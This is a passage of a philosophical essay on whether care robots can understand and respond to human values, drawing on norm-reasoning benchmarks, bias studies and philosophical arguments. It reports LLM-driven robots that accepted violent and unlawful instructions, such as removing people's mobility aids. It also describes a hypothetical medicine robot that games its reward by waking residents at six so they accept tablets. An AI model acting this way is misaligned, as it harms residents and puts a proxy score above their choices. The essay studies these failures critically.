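The models also received every situation in words. Schlegel and colleagues took two of the tests from a larger set but left out its part on recognising emotion from nonverbal cues, so they did not test whether a robot would hear that the resident had spoken more quietly than usual. According to earlier work they cite, software now matches people at recognising emotions from video, audio and text. But even if the robot correctly recognised that she was sad, it would not know from that alone whether she was sad about the tablets or about her late husband.

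They also argue in the machines' favour that people take these tests rested and trying their best, and often do worse in ordinary life because they are tired, busy or would rather not know what somebody feels. A nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may respond much less well than her test score suggests. A robot's software should perform equally well at any hour.

### From stories to scenes

The writer of a story has already picked out the facts that matter, but a robot has to find them in its camera images. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares how well five models reason about five norms presented in text and in pictures. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 98.75 per cent of the time with text and 92.5 per cent with pictures.

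Harder tests show much bigger gaps between models and people. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used videos that people filmed from their own point of view. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used photographs showing several people, and *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used small simulated communities.

| Setting | What the model has to do | Best model | People |
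|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Choose the best next action out of five options, and the right reason for it | 53.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 92.4% |
| Photograph | Choose what somebody standing where the camera is could suitably do next | 66.1% (GPT-5.4) | 94.5% (one person) |
| Simulated community | Work out a hidden rule, then finish a task without breaking it | 55.3% (Claude Opus 5) | 88.0% (the best result anyone achieved on each rule) |

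The human figures are less reliable than they look. One comes from a single person who answered 200 questions, and another from picking the best performer on each rule, so an average newcomer would probably score below 88 per cent.

The video test has 1,853 questions in which social norms tend to conflict. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and you should step towards him to help but keep your distance to stay safe. The best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there. Rezaei and colleagues examined models' errors on 100 of the tasks and attributed more than 70 per cent to reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

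A later model, Gemini 3 Flash, has done better on part of this test. Jung and colleagues ran it on 543 of the questions, and it chose the right action 66.9 per cent of the time, though this figure does not measure whether it could also pick the right reason. When they replaced "none of the above" with something another person in the video was doing, Gemini's accuracy fell to 32.4 per cent, and it chose that person's action more than half the time. An action from an unrelated video had much less effect, so an extra plausible option was not the main problem.

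Their photographs are designed to test this tendency. One is taken from where the umpire stands, behind home plate at a baseball game. Qwen3.5, an open-source model, selected the batter's action. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 per cent when the right response was to watch or wait, but only 50.9 per cent when it had to act. Telling the models not to copy anybody improved their scores, but they remained well below the human score.

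Suppose a care robot sees a therapist holding both of a resident's hands as she stands up. The robot would help by moving the footstool out of the resident's way. A robot with this weakness might instead roll forward and offer its own hands, leaving the footstool where she is about to step.

### Is the answer key right?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, asked people to review the official answers to the video test, and the reviewers often disagreed with them. For a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, for example, the official answer was about clearing up afterwards and left out the danger from the mower. Rezaei and colleagues offer a smaller, verified set of 200 questions, which may reduce this problem.

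*NoRA* replaces multiple choice with a test in which a model has to propose its own actions, list the visible facts and connect each fact to a reason. Two people independently annotated 20 of the clips in this way. They agreed well on which actions were reasonable (0.81 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) but less on which single action to take (0.61). So some of the gap between models and people on the older test may be reasonable disagreement.

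But the new test also found that models often gave the wrong reasons for an action, even though they usually proposed something plausible and noticed relevant facts. Even when the action is right, a wrong reason can lead to a wrong action later. For example, a robot may back away from a resident because it has classed her as an obstacle, when it should back away because she is frightened of it. It will crowd her again as soon as she is out of its path.

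### The rules of the house

Every care home has unwritten rules. *NormGym* opens with a new staff member who has to find out when she may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks, and a care robot would have to do the same.

To test whether models can learn such rules, the researchers put them into a grid world with five to nine other characters, in settings such as a café or a clothes shop. Each community had a hidden rule, which might forbid one of the exits or require the queue to bend in a certain way. The rules were arbitrary so that a model could not recall them from its training. Any character could break the rule, but a red cross then appeared over that character for everyone to see. The model had 200 steps to learn and then had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

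The models had little trouble with the tasks themselves. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of the goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule, against 44.0 per cent when it had to discover the rule. But the models learned poorly from others. Their beliefs improved most after they were penalised themselves, less after another character was penalised, and hardly at all when they watched characters behaving correctly. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody could go within six squares of a character from another group. It saw others do this 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the belief only after it was penalised itself.

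People prefer not to learn only from their own mistakes. Most participants said they had learned by watching the others, or by combining this with their own mistakes. In a care home, a robot that has to learn from its own mistakes can harm residents. For example, it might block a frail man's path to the toilet before it learns to keep that path clear.

The home can help, because the models mostly follow rules once they know them. Staff could write down that nobody sits in Mr Okafor's chair and that the news goes on at six, but they would forget some rules and have trouble putting others into words. The simulation was also easier than a real home in one way, because its penalties were public and immediate, while a resident may show disapproval by going quiet for an afternoon.

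The second premise is false for written knowledge about emotions and other minds, where models outscored the average person some time ago. It is much closer to true for working out what to do in a scene with several people and for learning local customs by watching. The skills also have to work together. If a robot got each of the five skills right 90 per cent of the time, and its failures were independent, it would get all five right in only about 59 per cent of the encounters that needed them all. High scores on separate tests can therefore overstate how well a robot would do over a whole morning. None of this supports the stronger claim that machines could never learn the skills.

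### Timing, touch and long acquaintance

No robot met a person in any of these tests. A reply that would seem kind if it came immediately can seem cold after four seconds. A nurse who takes a cup from a resident's hand can feel it trembling. If she has known the resident for two years, she may also have learned that the resident says "I'm fine" when hoping to be asked again.

Written tests leave all of this out. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that such studies mostly rely on answers to single prompts, not on long conversations in which a model would have to use what it already knew about somebody. Robots may eventually have an advantage here, because a robot could keep a record of every conversation with the resident, while an agency nurse on her first night has a page of notes. Keeping that record also creates a problem, discussed below.

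Many trials with physical robots test much simpler abilities. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, gives the example of Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and responds when people interact with it. In a trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some spent time with Paro, some with the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had their usual care. People talked to and looked at the working seal more than the switched-off one. In videos of the residents, researchers also saw more pleasure and less agitation with the working seal than with usual care, though a standard questionnaire about agitation showed no difference between the groups.

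The switched-off seal is a good control because it separates the effect of what the robot does from the comfort of holding something soft. The result suggests that a machine can hold people's attention, and perhaps calm them, with hardly any of the five skills. It doesn't show whether a robot could tell why somebody was refusing her tablets.

### Is the appearance of care enough?

Some philosophers think that care needs a relationship and that a machine can offer only the appearance of one, so a perfect score on every test so far would not persuade them. Nyholm reports that Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that a relationship is meaningful only between beings capable of affection and concern for each other. Van Wynsberghe, whose care-centred method took responsiveness as one of its four values, similarly thinks that robots that seem responsive deceive people into believing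 that the robot deserves something in return.

This argument reaches a different conclusion from the one about skills. If it succeeds, it shows that robots cannot *care* for people in the full sense. But a robot could still be value-responsive without feeling affection for anyone. When the robot takes away the wrong tablets, the resident is safer whether or not it has feelings about her.

The argument does identify something a robot cannot supply if the Sparrows are right. Sometimes it matters most to the resident that somebody cares how she is. Suppose she refuses her tablets on the anniversary of her husband's death and starts to talk about him. Even if a robot said exactly the right words, it would not give her a person who was sorry. A robot that responded well to this value would offer to ring her daughter.

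The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh answers the Sparrows that people cannot inspect one another's feelings either. The resident judges from her nurse's face, voice and behaviour that the nurse is concerned, and never checks whether there is a feeling behind them. On some days there may not be, because a tired nurse can sound warm by effort alone. Coeckelbergh argues that if appearances are enough for us to treat each other as caring, it is unfair to demand more from a robot that produces the same appearances.

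Coeckelbergh is right that nobody can demand proof of feelings. But the nurse's manner matters to the resident because it is usually evidence of concern, and the resident would feel cheated if she learned that the nurse had despised her all along. Even a nurse who has to make an effort to sound warm does so for the resident's sake. A robot's voice and face are much weaker evidence, because the resident has reason to think they would be the same whether or not the robot felt any concern. Coeckelbergh's argument shows that we rely on appearances, but we can still care a great deal about the feelings behind them.

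Experiments suggest that people care whether a reply comes from an AI. Schlegel and colleagues mention a study in which raters found ChatGPT's replies to patients on an online forum more empathic than doctors' replies. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and then gave them a reply. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies from other people, but people felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from an AI.

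The label could not have changed the wording or the quality of the advice. The recipients may have wanted somebody to have taken the trouble, as the Sparrows would expect, or they may have had a prejudice against machines that could fade as people get used to them. These were also single messages between strangers, and a resident who sees the same robot every day for a year might come to feel better or worse about it. Still, the finding gives firms an unpleasant incentive to make people forget that a robot is a machine, since it would then comfort them more.

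### A robot that seems to mind

People readily attribute human qualities to things that are not human, as when a child says her teddy bear is sad. This is called anthropomorphism. According to Nyholm, many researchers used to regard it as a mistake to correct, while designers of social robots make use of it. They give robots faces that show happiness or anger, and even personalities, because people then find the robots easier to deal with.

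The tool can harm the people it is used on. One resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing-home study wanted to walk back from therapy alone so as not to "burden" the robot. This looks like a small instance of what van Wynsberghe describes, since the resident would have risked a fall to be considerate towards a machine that could not benefit from it. Van Wynsberghe also worries that people who come to feel they owe something to robots may be less able and less inclined to give back to the care workers who look after them.

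A robot with good interpersonal skills can also win people's trust when nobody takes responsibility for what it says. Nyholm discusses a case from Yorick Wilks in which a companion robot advises an old woman on what to wear, but gets the weather wrong, and she falls ill. When somebody complains, the company points to the small print, which says that people use the robot at their own risk. If a friend had given her the advice, she could have blamed him and he could have apologised. A robot can say that it is sorry, but the company has already disclaimed responsibility. A robot that sounds more like a friend also makes her less likely to have read the small print.

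Attachment causes trouble even when the advice is good. A resident who has talked to the robot every evening may grieve for it if the firm goes out of business or an update replaces its voice.

Designers can reduce the deception without making the robot rude. Instead of saying "I'm worried about you," which implies that it has feelings, the robot could say "You haven't eaten since yesterday. Shall I ask Maria to come?" This still shows that it has registered what matters. Telling people plainly that they are talking to a machine also helps, though a resident with dementia may forget by the afternoon, and staff would have to decide how often to remind her.

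### Watching faces

Reading emotions is supposed to help a robot respond to people's values, but it threatens one of those values, privacy. The robot has to watch people's faces and listen to their voices, probably all day. It may then keep an hourly record of how each resident felt, which is more than most residents would tell their own children. A manager could use the same record to find out which nurse sounds impatient at the end of a shift.

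The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. So a school could not ordinarily use a tutoring robot that analyzed children's faces to detect embarrassment. Outside those settings, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people exposed to it.

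Because the care home is the nurse's workplace, the ban protects her from software that scores her mood. It probably does not cover the resident, who lives there, and the medical exception might apply to her in any case. The Act also does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, so the robot could look for a grimace of pain when it helps somebody out of a chair. But the same camera films both women, so the firm would have to stop the robot from analysing the nurse's face while she bends over the bed.

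The home could avoid much of this by having the robot ask the resident how she is and listen to what she says. That works less well for residents who can no longer put their feelings into words, who are also the least able to object to the camera.

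## Can a machine understand human values?

A con man may read people perfectly without caring about any of them. Many people doubt that a robot could respond to values for a similar reason. They accept that the care robot might learn to recognize fear in a resident's voice, but deny that it could ever understand why her fear matters.

"Understand" can mean at least four things here. Suppose the resident's daughter is visiting, and the robot has to decide whether to mention the laxative in the cup. It might simply predict what people will approve of, and keep quiet because it has learned that people object when it names a drug in front of a visitor. It might apply the value correctly in a new case, recognizing that privacy requires the same tact when the daughter is on a video call. It might also act for the sake of privacy, keeping quiet because speaking would expose the resident and not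 because keeping quiet has been rewarded. Or it might care whether the resident is embarrassed.

People can have some of these without the others. A devoted son who shouts the name of his mother's laxative down the corridor cares a great deal about her but fails to protect her privacy. If everyone in a home thinks that residents with dementia have no privacy left to protect, a robot could predict perfectly what they would approve of and still be wrong about privacy. Gabriel argues more generally that developers cannot make an AI ethical just by training it on people's existing choices, because what people choose or believe may differ from what they ought to do.

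"Acting for a reason" can be meant in a modest or a demanding sense. In the modest sense, the robot *tracks* a reason, meaning that its behaviour changes when the fact that provides the reason changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant things change. If the resident says that her daughter already knows about the laxative, a robot that tracks the reason stops being evasive about it. In the demanding sense, the robot must *take* the fact as a reason, which many philosophers think requires an attitude such as a belief. Anyone can test whether a robot tracks a reason, but it is much less clear how to test whether it has such an attitude.

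Critics of moral machines do not always make clear what they are denying. Graff notes that some may mean only that machines cannot be full moral agents, while others may mean that machines cannot even be functionally moral. Only the second claim, if true, would mean that a care robot cannot apply the concept of privacy correctly.

### Nobody can write morality down

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser set out two arguments against autonomous weapons. One of them, if it succeeds, covers care robots as well:

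1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can write that judgement down as rules.
2. Nobody can write it down.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Moral judgement may well be impossible to write down as a set of rules. John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however carefully drafted, will eventually give an answer that strikes a sensible person as wrong. "Never wake a sleeping resident" is a good rule, but a robot should break it if the corridor fills with smoke. An engineer can add "except in an emergency", but then the robot has to judge what counts as an emergency.

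It is less plausible that a machine needs the rules, because the programmers of a learning system write a procedure for learning from examples, and the system's behavior comes from those examples. John Searle imagined a "Chinese room" in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rulebooks, so that people outside the room think he understands them. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* replies that the story persuades us because we picture a program of fixed rules, like a calculator's, whereas neural networks learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units.

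This is an inadequate answer to Searle, because the man in his Chinese room could do a neural network's sums by hand and still know no Chinese. It is a better answer to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. Their argument assumes that the machine's rules are about morality, but the rules for adjusting a network's connections are only rules of arithmetic.

Some critics object that nobody can see how a learning system reaches its decisions. Big Questions Online answers that the same is true of people, who mostly act from habit and come up with reasons afterwards. That is fair, but a care home has long experience of human habits and can guess where a tired nurse will go wrong, whereas it has no comparable experience of robots.

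A version of the worry also applies to machines that learn. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that instructions are at best substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but it would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations but would soon need another.

With a learning system, somebody still has to choose what to reward. The robot that learned to offer tablets at six in the morning was rewarded when they were accepted, which was a poor stand-in for looking after people. The firm would still face a choice if it had the robot copy good people. Gabriel asks who the moral expert would be, and whether the training data should include people who are plainly unethical. These problems are a good reason to expect mistakes from robots that learn, but they do not show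 that such robots cannot apply values. Children also learn partly from stand-ins, such as a parent's smile, and most of them later learn the difference between the stand-in and the value.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that moral reasoning is intractable for machines that infer their moral principles from examples. The argument relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish.

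Turing's proof seems too general to show that machines are at a special disadvantage in making moral decisions. It rules out a procedure that can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, but a care robot does not need one. An engineer can give the robot two seconds to decide and have it fetch a nurse if it runs out of time. People also stop deliberating before they have finished, often because somebody is waiting. The argument would need evidence that people can settle moral questions that no computation could, and Turing's proof does not provide it.

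### Good decisions for no reason

The other argument from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser does not depend on rules. As a later reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises it, deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as good as a human's, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

This argument combines the claim that a machine cannot act for reasons in the demanding sense, because it has no attitudes, with the claim that we should not leave killing to something that cannot act for the right reasons. In support, Purves and his co-authors consider a sociopathic soldier who shoots only the people he may lawfully shoot, but is unmoved by the reasons for sparing anyone else. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more uneasy about a government that recruited thousands like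 him. But they accept that if a weapon made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do, this might outweigh the unease.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal either. Soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, and some kill from hatred or revenge. A machine cannot act for any reason, right or wrong, so the paper argues that it is the better choice.

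This reply is good as far as motives go. But a machine that feels no hatred can still do what a hateful person would do, and its lack of a motive might not comfort the victim much. A hateful person may send the machine, or it may have learned from what hateful people wrote.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, extend the worry from weapons to the many other decisions people will hand over to robots, including some about who gets benefits and who bears burdens. Robots plausibly lack capacities, such as empathy, that people rely on to make these decisions. But the two cases differ, because when the care robot takes away tablets the resident shouldn't take, she wants them gone and loses nothing if the robot has no attitude towards her safety. Motives matter more when an act is supposed to express one, as an apology does.

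This argument applies whether or not the robot learns, because a robot that learned from nurses may have no more attitudes than one that follows a list. But learning does affect tracking, because a robot with a list tracks only the facts its programmers thought of, while a robot that learns may pick up others, including some it should ignore.

### Adam and the app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father, a utilitarian philosopher, is in a coma. If the doctors do all they can, the father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam does not know what to do, so he downloads an app that was trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists and reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. He follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

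Sparrow shows what has gone wrong here by comparing Adam with two other men. Brian uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. Charles takes his car to a good garage and does what the mechanic recommends. Neither is shallow for relying on somebody else's answer, and if it turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they chose sensibly. Adam can't console himself this way, because the decision and any remorse are his own.

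Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it, so nobody else can take it over.
2. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. Someone who has sat by a dying parent can stand behind words that would be glib from somebody else.
3. A machine has no life of this kind, and we cannot make sense of its feeling remorse.
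4. So a machine can neither face a moral dilemma nor speak with authority about one.

He says that, for this reason, systems that learn would fail just as those with programmed rules would. If the value of moral advice depends on who gives it, nobody can collect a body of ethical truths and train a machine on it. At best, the machine could help as a book does, by explaining how to think about a problem.

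Sparrow is right about Adam. A daughter who has to decide whether her mother should continue a painful treatment should not leave the decision to the care robot, even if its advice is usually good. But his argument does not show that the robot's advice would be bad. Sparrow holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and he grants that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. He denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is. This may be true of Adam's dilemma, but a care home can count how often its robot reveals a resident's medication to visitors.

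Sparrow's conclusion is most useful as a claim about people. If the machine faces no dilemma, its designers and users still do, and they are responsible for what it does. He says that where the stakes are high enough, this may be a strong reason not to use AI at all. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics who have considered the question agree that a human being must be responsible for a machine's actions. They describe two problems with this: an AI system may make it impossible to say who is responsible, or people may blame someone for events she could not control. A night nurse in charge of four robots on three floors has good reason to worry about being blamed in this way.

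The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. A care robot with this ability might stop blocking the toilet door after a nurse told it off. That would be useful, but it wouldn't make the robot accountable. The nurse would have corrected the robot much as someone adjusts a thermostat, and it could learn to avoid the nurse instead of the doorway.

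### Moral zombies

Véliz thinks machines fall short because they don't feel. She imagines "moral zombies", creatures that behave exactly as people do, giving to charity, betraying their friends and apologising afterwards, but have no experiences. In her view, algorithms are already partly like this, and neither they nor the zombies are moral agents.

Her argument depends on three claims. Understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is like. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. And there is not enough evidence to think that algorithms feel.

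Suppose a robot offers to carry an old man's shopping. On Véliz's account, his aching arms do not give the robot a reason to help, because it has no desire to relieve him and does not know what an aching arm feels like. The sight of him only triggers an instruction. The "values" of such a machine are items on a list, perhaps each with a number showing how much it counts.

This leads Véliz to merge Moor's explicit ethical agents with his full ethical agents, which are also conscious. She thinks nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without being able to feel. This is the stronger claim Graff had in mind. If it is true, a robot would have to be able to suffer in order to respond well to values.

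She considers the objection that behaving like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. She replies that machines may never behave quite like moral agents, since they pursue stand-ins for human values, and that calling them moral agents lets the people who built them avoid responsibility. She is right about responsibility, since locking up a robot would punish nobody. That is an excellent reason not to call a robot a moral agent, but it is not evidence about which situations a robot can handle.

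Another objection is that algorithms lack moral agency only because they are not yet intelligent enough. Véliz replies that psychopaths may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments, yet feel no remorse or sympathy. Her example shows that intelligence does not guarantee caring. But psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure, so sentience does not guarantee caring either. This does not refute Véliz, who claims only that sentience is necessary, but sympathy seems to matter more than sentience in her example.

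It is also doubtful that applying a value requires feeling. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can learn that stepping on someone's foot hurts and can stop when asked. Véliz could reply that they have felt other kinds of suffering and can use those to imagine physical pain. That may well be how they do it, but it does not show that this is the only way.

Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can *persuade* an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it. This is out of date as a description of behaviour. A robot that runs on a language model may change its plan when a nurse tells it that the resident is allergic to the tablets. Véliz could fairly answer that the robot still does not treat the allergy as a reason in the demanding sense, and the fact that it learned from examples is no evidence against her.

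Nobody knows whether machines will ever feel. Big Questions Online treats all such limits as empirical questions. It recalls that Auguste Comte said in the 1830s that science could never discover what the sun is made of, just as scientists were working out how to do so from sunlight. The comparison is a useful warning against confident predictions, but Comte was proved wrong by a measurement that settled the question, and there is no agreed measurement of whether a machine feels anything.

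### Virtue instead of alignment

Even people who think machines can act well disagree about what engineers should aim for. Much AI safety research aims at value alignment, which means matching a system's goals to human values. In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Vallor (2020) object that this research tends to use ideas that are convenient for computers, such as utility functions (which give each outcome a score) and agents' preferences. These ideas have no ethical content of their own, since a utility function can rank burglaries as easily as acts of kindness. Wallach and Vallor argue that once machines match or far exceed human intelligence, nobody can guarantee that they will be safe and do good unless they have something like virtue.

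A virtue is a settled disposition to act well, which a person acquires through practice. Acting from virtue might differ from weighing values. Suppose the medicine robot gives a resident's freedom to refuse a weight of 2 and her health a weight of 4. It will wake her at six to catch her half asleep whenever the weighted total favors doing so. A nurse of good character would not calculate the total, because she does not consider tricking a resident an option.

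Gabriel gives some technical support to this suspicion. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, fits most easily with moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. Rights are harder to build in because they are supposed to hold even when breaking them would raise the total. Some theories also require an agent to understand what a reason is and test its reasons before it acts. The way engineers build a system may therefore limit which values they can give it.

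If Véliz is right, though, a robot can have only reliable habits, not virtues, so Wallach and Vallor's claim depends on whether such habits count as "something like" virtue. An inspector could not examine the robot's character directly, so she would have to watch what it did in many situations, as people do when they judge one another's characters. She would end up running the same tests that she would use for an aligned robot. Wallach and Vallor's claim also concerns machines far more capable than one that carries tablets. For the care robot, some options should be ruled out however well they score, and engineers can do that with hard constraints.

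Van de Poel judged in 2020 that engineers could not yet build ethical sensitivity into machines. He thought artificial agents might never acquire emotions or moral agency. He may still be right about emotions, but his judgement about sensitivity predates every model whose results appear below.

### Changing one word

The tests of robot constitutions and video scenes from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models often notice when a value is at stake. There is less evidence that they understand the reasons for a sensible action, since Li, Ma and colleagues found that models often gave the wrong ones.

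*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested tracking more directly, on older models. It used a common way of controlling a robot with a language model. The model receives a sentence to complete and a fixed list of options, and assigns each option a probability. The robot then takes the most likely one. For example, an office-cleaning robot has to predict whether a room will be clean, acceptable or dirty from a description of the person who uses it.

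Azeem and colleagues then changed only the description of the person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age. They included some offensive terms, because people who talk freely to robots will use them. They tested GPT-3.5, which many robotics papers had used, and Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a local computer.

| What the robot decides | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
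| Which expression to show | Sadness for Palestinian, blind, "mute" and paralysed people and amputees | Disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people; fear for Arab people |
| Whether a room will be dirty | At least 80% likely for "Gypsy" people, people with ADHD, children, teenagers and the young | More than 50% likely only for Black people |
| Whether somebody is a high security risk | Almost never, but about 50% likely for Iraqi people | At least 70% likely for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people |
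| Who gets low priority in a rescue | White and able-bodied people, atheists and others | White people, Americans, Kenyans and others |

Unlike the other results, the rescue results mostly put members of dominant groups last. Azeem and colleagues regard this as largely positive, because disasters tend to hit disadvantaged groups harder. But skin colour is a poor guide to how urgently a person needs help, and a white woman under a collapsed roof may need it as urgently as anyone else.

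One result shows especially clearly a failure to track reasons. On the question about dirty rooms, Azeem and colleagues found bias against "Gypsy" people but not against "Romani" people, although the two words refer to the same group in English and no fact about the room had changed. Many Romani people regard "Gypsy" as a slur, and the model may have learned to associate the word with the contempt that often accompanies it. GPT-3.5 also predicted a dirty room for a white man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD, so its answers did not even follow one prejudice consistently.

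The models handled cultural differences badly too. Some roboticists want a robot to adjust how close it stands to what people from different cultures prefer. When Azeem and colleagues asked the models for these preferences, GPT-3.5 predicted that only autistic people would want the robot to stay far away, and Mistral predicted this of atheists and Jewish people. Azeem and colleagues count keeping a large distance as harmful, which is sometimes debatable, since some autistic people may want it. But a Jewish resident who saw the robot approach everyone else would have reason to complain. Newer models may know far more about cultures, but in *NormGym* they were still poor at learning a community's rules by watching. A robot could ask each resident where she would like it to stand, and then it would not need to know about her culture or work out the community's rules.

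Azeem and colleagues also tested models with free-form instructions, and every model failed. The models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions, including some to take away people's mobility aids and some that amounted to sexual predation.

These results are alarming, but they are weak evidence about the robots of 2026. Both models in the table are far less capable than current ones, and developers have had time to train such answers out. No robot acted on the models' answers, and the researchers forced the models to choose from short lists. They also put the personal description into every prompt, whether or not it was relevant. That last condition is fairly realistic, though, because a care robot might learn a resident's religion by chatting with her, or get a guess at her ethnicity from its camera software, and then pass that information on to the model.

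A robot that followed Mistral's answers would have shown disgust to Muslims, even though Mistral presumably felt no contempt for anybody. This result also counts against the argument that a machine is safer than a soldier because it cannot act for a wrong reason.

The method will stay useful for longer than the numbers. A firm can write a few hundred situations from the care home and change one irrelevant detail in each, such as the resident's nationality or the word used for it. The robot's decision should stay the same. If 2 per cent of decisions changed, then in a home where the robot offers tablets 90 times a day, nearly two decisions a day could depend on how someone had filled in a form. The firm should then change one relevant detail in each situation, such as whether a visitor is present, and check that the decision does change. Without this second check, a robot that always did the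 same thing would pass.

Getting somebody to run the test may be harder than writing it. Azeem and colleagues cite a study by Widder and Nafus, who found that AI developers often call fairness important but treat it as somebody else's problem, with model builders and application builders each leaving it to the other.

### Knowing is not complying

A robot could pass all of these tests and still behave badly. The medicine robot might answer correctly that a resident's refusal deserves respect, then wake her at six because its training rewarded getting residents to accept their medicine. People also act against what they know, as when someone who can explain the harms of smoking still smokes.

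Asking a robot about values is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does, especially when respecting a value makes it slower or lowers its score. The firm should test the medicine robot when it is behind schedule and a resident wants to talk.

A machine can also comply without knowing anything, as the bathroom camera shutter does.

### What the care robot needs

Big Questions Online mentions a robot that might soon help the writer's ninety-year-old mother into the bath. The robot would have to balance its duty to protect her against her rights to privacy and bodily integrity. If she tells it to let go of her arm, it should do so when she is sitting safely on the edge of the bath, but hold on when she has one foot in the water and is starting to slip.

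To do this, the robot has to apply safety and bodily integrity correctly in positions missing from its training images, and track the facts that determine which should take priority. It must respond to where her weight is, not to her accent or the word her file uses for her nationality. Predicting approval would not be enough, because a family that worries mostly about falls might approve of a robot that never let go, even though she would be the one held.

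None of this requires the robot to care about her, or to take her slipping foot as a reason in the demanding sense. If Véliz is right that it can do neither, the robot may still be good enough to bathe her, provided it passes the tests. Sparrow's argument limits what else the home may use it for. If the mother says she wants no more treatment, the robot can pass this on word for word, but someone who can be held responsible for the decision has to talk with her in person.

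## Should only value-sensitive robots be developed?

A care robot may be able to respond to values well enough to help somebody into the bath, but it does not follow that every robot should have to. The argument for the restriction has four premises:

1. Robots affect things that people value, such as their safety and privacy.
2. Autonomous robots meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
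3. In those situations, only a value-responsive robot will act acceptably.
4. It is wrong to build robots that will act unacceptably.

If all four are true, it is wrong to build autonomous robots that are not value-responsive. This conclusion is already narrower than the restriction, because it covers only autonomous robots.

Few people doubt that robots affect what people value. Most robots that work among people will also encounter situations their designers did not foresee, though Wallach acknowledges that designers can anticipate every situation if the application is simple enough.

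The last premise is too strict, because every machine eventually does something unacceptable, including the value-responsive ones. A more sensible premise would be that it is wrong to build a robot that acts unacceptably more often than some alternative. The alternatives include putting a robot behind a fence, employing a nurse, and leaving the job undone.

Wallach's own alternative to building moral machines was to stop expanding what autonomous robots do. Someone who prefers this alternative can accept everything he says and still reject the idea that only value-sensitive robots should be developed, because she would keep using robots without that sensitivity in jobs that don't require it.

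### Is a safe robot enough?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) recommend, roughly, keeping robots in suitable jobs. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without real-time human input, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. This is close to a sophisticated value-responsive robot. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building such robots and reject them all.

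The most relevant reason for giving robots moral reasoning is that it would stop them from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that many machines can hurt people, and engineers have always handled this by adding safety features or limiting where the machines are used. Lawnmowers have blade guards, lift doors have sensors, and chainsaws are not normally used in nurseries. If the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safe robots and describe them as safe robots.

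*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) answers the critique reason by reason, with eight co-authors who reply separately and often disagree. One of them, Fabio Fossa, imagines a patient, physically weak but of sound mind, who decides to stop eating. Her robot carer keeps feeding her without ever injuring her. The robot is safe, but many people would think it was doing her a serious wrong.

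Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only has to be safe. But they think a robot may need moral judgement in three kinds of case:

- Somebody will come to harm if the robot does nothing.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

They add that handing the judgement to a human must also be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

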